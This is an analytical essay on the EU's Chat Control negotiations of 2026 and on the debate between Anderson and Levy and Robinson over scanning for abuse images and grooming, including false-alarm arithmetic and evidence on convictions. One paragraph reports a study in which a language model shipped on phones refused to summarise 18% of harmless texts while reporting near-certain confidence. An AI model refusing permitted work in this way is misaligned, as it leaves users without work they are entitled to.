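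The IWF argues mainly for detecting known images, and says the technology for this is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, a coalition of children's rights groups has asked for a permanent law that would let companies search for all kinds of child sexual abuse, including grooming. Both are clearly concerned for victims, and nothing suggests that either wants political surveillance. But the coalition's demand shows why a limit to known images might not last. Children also suffer abuse that isn't in any database of known images, so there will always be a serious argument for searching more widely.

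In July 2026, the EU restored the exemption until 3 April 2028 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1881. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* notes that Parliament's amendments excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. The supposedly temporary regime will by then have lasted almost seven years, with one gap. This shows how hard it is to give up scanning once investigators depend on it, although lawmakers made the new version narrower.

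### The talks of late 2026

The Council and Parliament are still negotiating the permanent law. By June 2026 they had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content, which was Parliament's condition for discussing detection. The main dispute at that point was whether services may voluntarily scan all their users or must scan only suspects, as Meister (2026) explains in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*.

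A sixth round of talks on 29 September did not settle the dispute. Alexandersson (2026) reports in *Chat Control 2*, a campaigner's summary of a Council note, that the Council presidency had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments objected to orders against particular users, and others to orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning. According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, at least nine countries wanted services to be able to search for known images, new images and grooming. France and Hungary called grooming a red line.

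The exclusion of encrypted messages is now in doubt as well. According to the German Bar Association, a leaked document published by the French outlet Contexte on 1 December shows that Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, has proposed removing the explicit protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association warns that this could permit client-side scanning (Reuter 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Removing the protection would not oblige anyone to scan encrypted messages. But Abelson and colleagues warned that once scanners were widespread, only the law would protect people, and this legal protection was challenged less than six months after negotiators provisionally agreed to it.

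Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The letter shows that specialist opposition extends well beyond the fourteen people who wrote the 2021 paper.

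The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and negotiators hope to finish on 8 December. Reuter wrote on the day of the meeting that a deal by 8 December was far from certain. If the talks fail, the temporary rules, which exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, will continue to apply until April 2028.

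## Can software find grooming in everyone's messages, and would that protect children?

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, the GCHQ technical directors whom Anderson was answering, thought the debate about scanning had focused too much on known images. Their paper, *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), sorts online child sexual abuse into seven types, because a measure that works against one may be useless against another. Three types involve only offenders, who swap abuse images, message each other privately, or talk in groups. The other four are offenders grooming children, people watching abuse streamed live, teenagers sending each other sexual pictures of themselves, and ordinary users passing on a shocking image as a joke or out of disgust.

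Levy and Robinson suggest detecting grooming with language models "running entirely locally on the client", meaning on the user's own device. If a conversation began to resemble grooming, the phone would warn the possible victim and suggest reporting it to one of the service's human moderators. In some cases the phone would refer the conversation automatically. The moderators would correct the model's mistakes. Levy and Robinson argue that this kind of client-side scanning can be made safe.

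Anderson's arithmetic applies to systems that send flagged messages to somebody else without asking the user. If the phone only warns the child, a false alarm may cause some confusion, but nothing leaves the phone unless the child decides to report the message. Anderson accepts that an alarm under the user's control might well be lawful. He doubts that the child could reach a moderator, because human intervention costs money and companies try to limit it.

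### How many false alarms?

Anderson writes that it is hard to get the error rate of software that relies on text alone much below 5–10%. He estimates that a messaging service could not deploy a filter with a false-positive rate (the share of innocent messages it flags) above 0.01%, and that the filter would need a rate of 0.001% to be effective. People in the EU send and receive about 10 billion messages a day, so even a 0.001% rate would produce 100,000 false alarms daily. A 10% rate would produce a billion, or 625 a day for each of Europe's 1.6 million police officers.

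The UK's National Crime Agency handles about 100,000 reports a year from NCMEC, which Anderson says takes 200 staff. At that pace, checking 100,000 messages a day would take 73,000 people. That is a rough upper limit, since checking one message should be quicker than handling a full report. Anderson attributes the staffing figure to Levy and Robinson, but it does not appear to be in their paper.

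The share of alarms that are true also depends on how rare grooming is. If p is the share of messages that belong to grooming, s is the share of those that the scanner catches, and f is the false-positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are true = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Nobody knows p, the share of private messages that belong to grooming. For illustration, the table uses one in 100,000 and a scanner that catches 80% of grooming messages, which gives 80,000 true alarms a day.

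| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 billion | 0.008% |
| 5% | 500 million | 0.016% |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 7% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 44% |

On these assumptions, most alarms would be false even at the rate Anderson considers effective. Levy and Robinson also discuss base rates, in a section criticising AI that looks only at metadata, such as who contacts whom and when. Anderson reads that section as an admission that machine learning doesn't work well on content either, which goes further than their argument. But the formula does apply equally to models that analyse text.

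Anderson's calculation probably exaggerates the number of false alarms in two ways. His 5–10% error rate comes from his research group's experience with extremism, fraud and spam, not from a test on grooming, and he doesn't separate false positives from other errors. He also counts each message as a separate test, whereas a grooming detector would normally judge a conversation as a whole. If two friends exchange 200 harmless messages in a day, a 10% error rate per message would produce about twenty false alarms, but a detector that judges the whole conversation can produce only one. Even so, ten billion messages a day in conversations of that length would make 50 million conversations, and wrongly flagging 10% of them would produce five million false alarms a day.

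### The Commission's 10%

Anderson accuses the European Commission of getting this arithmetic wrong. By his account, an internal document assumed 10% false positives and then calculated them as 10% of a million true positives. He says the Commission should have taken 10% of all messages processed, which gives his figure of a billion false alarms a day.

The charge depends on what the Commission meant by "10% false positives". According to Patrick Breyer's *Leak on chat control*, a press release from an opponent of the law, the Commission expected one in ten conversations flagged for possible grooming to be innocent, which makes the 10% a share of alarms rather than of innocent messages. If Breyer describes the estimate correctly, the Commission did not make the mistake Anderson alleges.

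The Commission's estimate still assumes a remarkably accurate scanner. If one alarm in ten is false, a million true alarms come with about 111,000 false ones. Anderson does not say what period the million covers. If it is a day, the scanner would wrongly flag about 0.001% of messages, which is Anderson's standard for an effective filter. If it is a year, it would wrongly flag about one innocent message in 33 million, a rate more than 300 times lower. A year seems more likely, because companies sent NCMEC only 29.4 million reports of all kinds worldwide in 2021.

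Patrick Breyer calls the 10% an unverifiable claim by the software's manufacturer and thinks it is much too low. He also reports that the Commission said companies would not have to check the software's reports before passing them on. He warns of more than three million wrongly disclosed chats and photographs a year, a figure he extrapolated by applying the estimate for grooming to all reports to NCMEC, including those of images.

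The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) now provides some evidence from a working system. It collects data from five companies that scan voluntarily, and describes only Yubo, a social app for young people, as detecting grooming. Yubo's moderators took no action on 20% of the cases its software flagged as grooming in 2023, and on 13% in 2024.

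Those results are close to the Commission's 10%, and they show that false alarms need not far outnumber true ones. But Yubo scans on its own servers, where it can also use account data. People use the app to meet strangers, so grooming is probably more common there than in ordinary family chats, which raises the share of alarms that are true even if the false-positive rate stays the same. Yubo did not say how much it scanned, so nobody can calculate its false-positive rate, and its figures leave out any grooming the software missed.

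### Can a phone recognise grooming?

Anderson thought little of the research that Levy and Robinson cited. Patrick Bours and Halvor Kulsrud had built detectors that needed, on average, between 26 and 161 messages to raise an alarm. An alarm after 26 messages might come in time if the offender spends weeks winning a child's trust, but it would be late if the offender moves fast.

The training data worried Anderson more. One dataset contrasted sexual conversations between adults with ordinary conversations. The other came from adults pretending to groom other adults, who were pretending to be children. The detectors ended up looking for words such as "sweetie", and Anderson saw no evidence that they would work on real messages. He added that nobody had independently assessed the chat scanner from Microsoft's Project Artemis, which the American organisation Thorn distributed. Microsoft said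 the technique was not a complete solution.

Later work has used more realistic conversations. Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, tested language models on predators' chats with real victims, police officers and decoys. The models failed to flag cases in which the predator used indirect or coded language. These are false negatives, so they don't bear directly on Anderson's 5–10%, but they matter a great deal for a scanner meant to protect children.

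Training on real conversations raises its own privacy problem, because somebody has to collect them. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (2025) explores federated learning, in which many devices help train a model without handing over their messages, and differential privacy, which adds noise so that the model reveals little about any one example. These methods could make it easier to train on real grooming cases. The paper also notes that few researchers have tried to detect grooming early enough for somebody to intervene.

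Language models have improved greatly since 2022, and some now run on ordinary phones. But the confidence scores of small models are not necessarily a good guide to when they might be wrong. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (August 2026) tested a language model that its maker already ships on consumer devices. The model refused to summarise 18% of harmless texts. It reported about 99% confidence whether its answers were right or wrong, and its scores distinguished the two no better than chance. The paper did not test grooming detection, and a classifier trained for that job might well do better. But a developer couldn't reduce false alarms simply by ignoring the cases where this model reported low confidence.

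It is unclear whether Anderson's error rates still hold in 2026. Cutting an error rate from 5% to 0.001% would take a 5,000-fold improvement. A convincing test would measure false alarms on ordinary private conversations in all the EU's languages, using a model small enough to run on a cheap phone. Testing in every language matters because automatic filters often work much less well outside English. Anderson cites a report that Facebook's software caught about a quarter of hate speech in English and around 2% in Arabic.

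The British bill would also have allowed searches for terrorist recruitment. Anderson objects that nobody can define extremism precisely enough to search for it, and that the security services would presumably supply the training examples. He would rather have the police watch for violence against women, because most terrorist murderers in Europe since 2001 had first attacked a female relative, according to a study by Joan Smith. This signal has the same base-rate problem, since very few men who beat a relative go on to commit terrorism. But beating a relative is already a crime, so it is worth investigating even if the man turns out not to be a terrorist.

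### Reports, arrests and prosecutions

Anderson also argues that even an accurate scanner would miss most of the harm, because violence against children happens largely in families, and software that reads a child's messages is unlikely to detect abuse by someone in the same house. He cites a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection of 150 people whose abusers had recorded them and whose images had reached the internet. The main abuser was a family member in 82% of the cases with several abusers, and a lone abuser was a family member about half the time.

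Online detection can be useful even if abuse at home is more common. A minority of offences can still involve very many children, and Anderson himself quotes the US Department of Justice's 2016 judgement that sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) was the fastest-growing online threat to children. The Canadian survey also partly supports image scanning, because abuse within the families had left pictures that a scanner might find. Anderson accepts that server-side scanning occasionally leads the police to a man who is abusing his stepchild. The survey is better evidence against relying on text scanning than against image scanning, because text scanning looks for people approaching children online, which a parent or stepparent rarely needs to do.

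Most of Anderson's figures for the results of scanning in Britain come from Levy and Robinson.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports to NCMEC from the whole world, 2021 | 29.4 million |
| Reports NCMEC sent to the NCA | 102,842 |
| Reports the NCA referred to local police | 20,038 |
| Suspects arrested or interviewed under caution | More than 6,500 |
| Prosecutions for indecent images | 750 (Anderson's estimate) |

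The first drop is mostly because other countries' reports never go to the NCA. There was roughly one arrest or interview for every sixteen reports the NCA received. Anderson does not explain how he reached 750, but he notes that about 12% of all British investigations into child sexual abuse led to a charge, and 12% of 6,500 is 780. Cases that begin with an image might lead to charges more often than the average case. He compares his estimate with the 27,233 prosecutions for indecent images in 2019 and concludes that NCMEC's reports accounted for well under 3% of them. If the true number were three times his estimate, the share would still be about 8%.

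Scanning could also help children without leading to prosecutions. Levy and Robinson say that the police safeguarded 8,700 children (Anderson writes 8,500). Anderson replies that "safeguarded" can mean that social workers took a child into care, rightly or wrongly, or merely that a parent accepted a caution. He is right that the number doesn't show how many children were safer afterwards, but that doesn't mean none were.

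Anderson's best evidence on convictions comes from Germany. For about two years, until 2010, telephone and internet companies there had to keep records of their customers' connections. A 2011 study by the Max Planck Institute for criminal law compared the periods before, during and after this requirement, and also looked at Switzerland, which kept such records for longer. According to Anderson, the study found that the records did not deter crime, help solve it or increase convictions.

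This result is a reason for caution about claims that more surveillance data must mean more convictions. It is weaker evidence against scanning, because the companies kept connection records and did not search messages for abuse. It also fits a little awkwardly with Anderson's claim elsewhere in the paper that traffic data is much more useful to the police than message content.

According to newer figures from the European Commission, NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024, while the number of images, videos and other files in its reports fell from 5.24 million to 2.65 million. Neither change by itself shows whether abuse became more or less common, because companies may have changed what they looked for or reported.

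EU countries are supposed to supply statistics on how many children they identify and how many offenders they convict. The Commission complains that many sent their data late, and that some sent only part of it or none before publication. Supporters of scanning need these statistics to show that it protects children, and critics need them because you can't tell from a small number of prosecutions how much abuse the police stopped.

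### When the alarm is wrong

Anderson thinks that Levy and Robinson rely too heavily on moderators to correct mistakes. He retells a New York Times report about a father who photographed his toddler's swollen genitals at a nurse's request and sent the pictures to a doctor, who prescribed antibiotics. The man's phone also automatically uploaded a picture to Google, which classified it as abuse and suspended his accounts. The police investigated and cleared him, but he still didn't have his accounts back when Anderson wrote.

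This was server-side scanning of an image, so we can't infer from it how often a text scanner would be wrong. But it does show that an innocent person can lose years of email and photographs even after the police have accepted their explanation. According to the European Commission, Google users in the EU appealed against 297 such suspensions in 2023, and Google restored 10 accounts. In 2024 they appealed against 216, and Google restored 19. Nobody outside Google can tell how many of the rejected appeals came from innocent people.

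Fear of liability gives companies a reason to block accounts even when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a scanner estimates a 60% chance that somebody is grooming a child. If the company does nothing and the child comes to harm, a civil court might hold it liable, since civil courts decide cases on what is more likely than not. Anderson would like somebody to call the child and ask, but he expects companies to block the suspect's account because it is cheaper. A company could face the same pressure under a system designed only to warn children if it learned of the warnings.

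His longest example involves two imaginary 16-year-olds at the same British school, Alice and Bob. Their relationship is legal, but an intimate video of Alice is not, because the law on indecent images covers everyone under 18. After they break up, Bob makes an ambiguous remark about the video, Alice answers angrily, and the next day the video appears online. Their friends Carol, Dave and Eve comment on it.

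Possessing such an image is a strict-liability offence in Britain, so the prosecution does not have to prove bad intent. If Alice reports Bob, she admits to having made an illegal video. Her parents and teachers cannot lawfully keep it as evidence. Her friends may also have committed an offence, and the NCA can keep their names on file forever, which might later bar them from some jobs. Prosecutors normally don't prosecute teenagers like these, but they don't guarantee it. Anderson concludes that Alice might sensibly decide to say nothing.

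A scanner could find the video, but it would report Alice and her friends along with Bob. Anderson says about a third of teenagers send each other explicit images, so such cases would not be rare. That is a reason to change the law whether or not anyone builds the scanner.

### Anderson's alternatives

Anderson would start by making it easier for children to ask for help. He says apps should let them leave a threatening conversation quickly, reach a moderator and save messages as evidence. He cites research in which half the victims of serious sextortion tried to report it to the platform and 89% told friends or family. He wants heavy fines for companies that ignore complaints or are slow to remove illegal material. He also wants Parliament to require proof of intent for image offences. Until it does, he wants prosecutors to protect teachers and social workers who handle such images to help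 a child.

The rest of his programme has little to do with technology. He would raise child benefit, hire more social workers, and have local police prioritise family violence. He also says nobody should think about expanding scanning until the authorities can deal properly with the false positives they already have.

Reporting tools can't help a child who doesn't realise that a new friend is dangerous, and the same research implies that half the victims of serious sextortion never tried to tell the platform. Levy and Robinson's warning on the phone might help some of them, and it would fit well with Anderson's demand for moderators who answer reports. Anderson doesn't estimate how much abuse his own measures would prevent. He argues for spending more on social workers and local police because of where most abuse happens, but that proposal needs the same evidence about outcomes that he asks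 for when others propose scanning.
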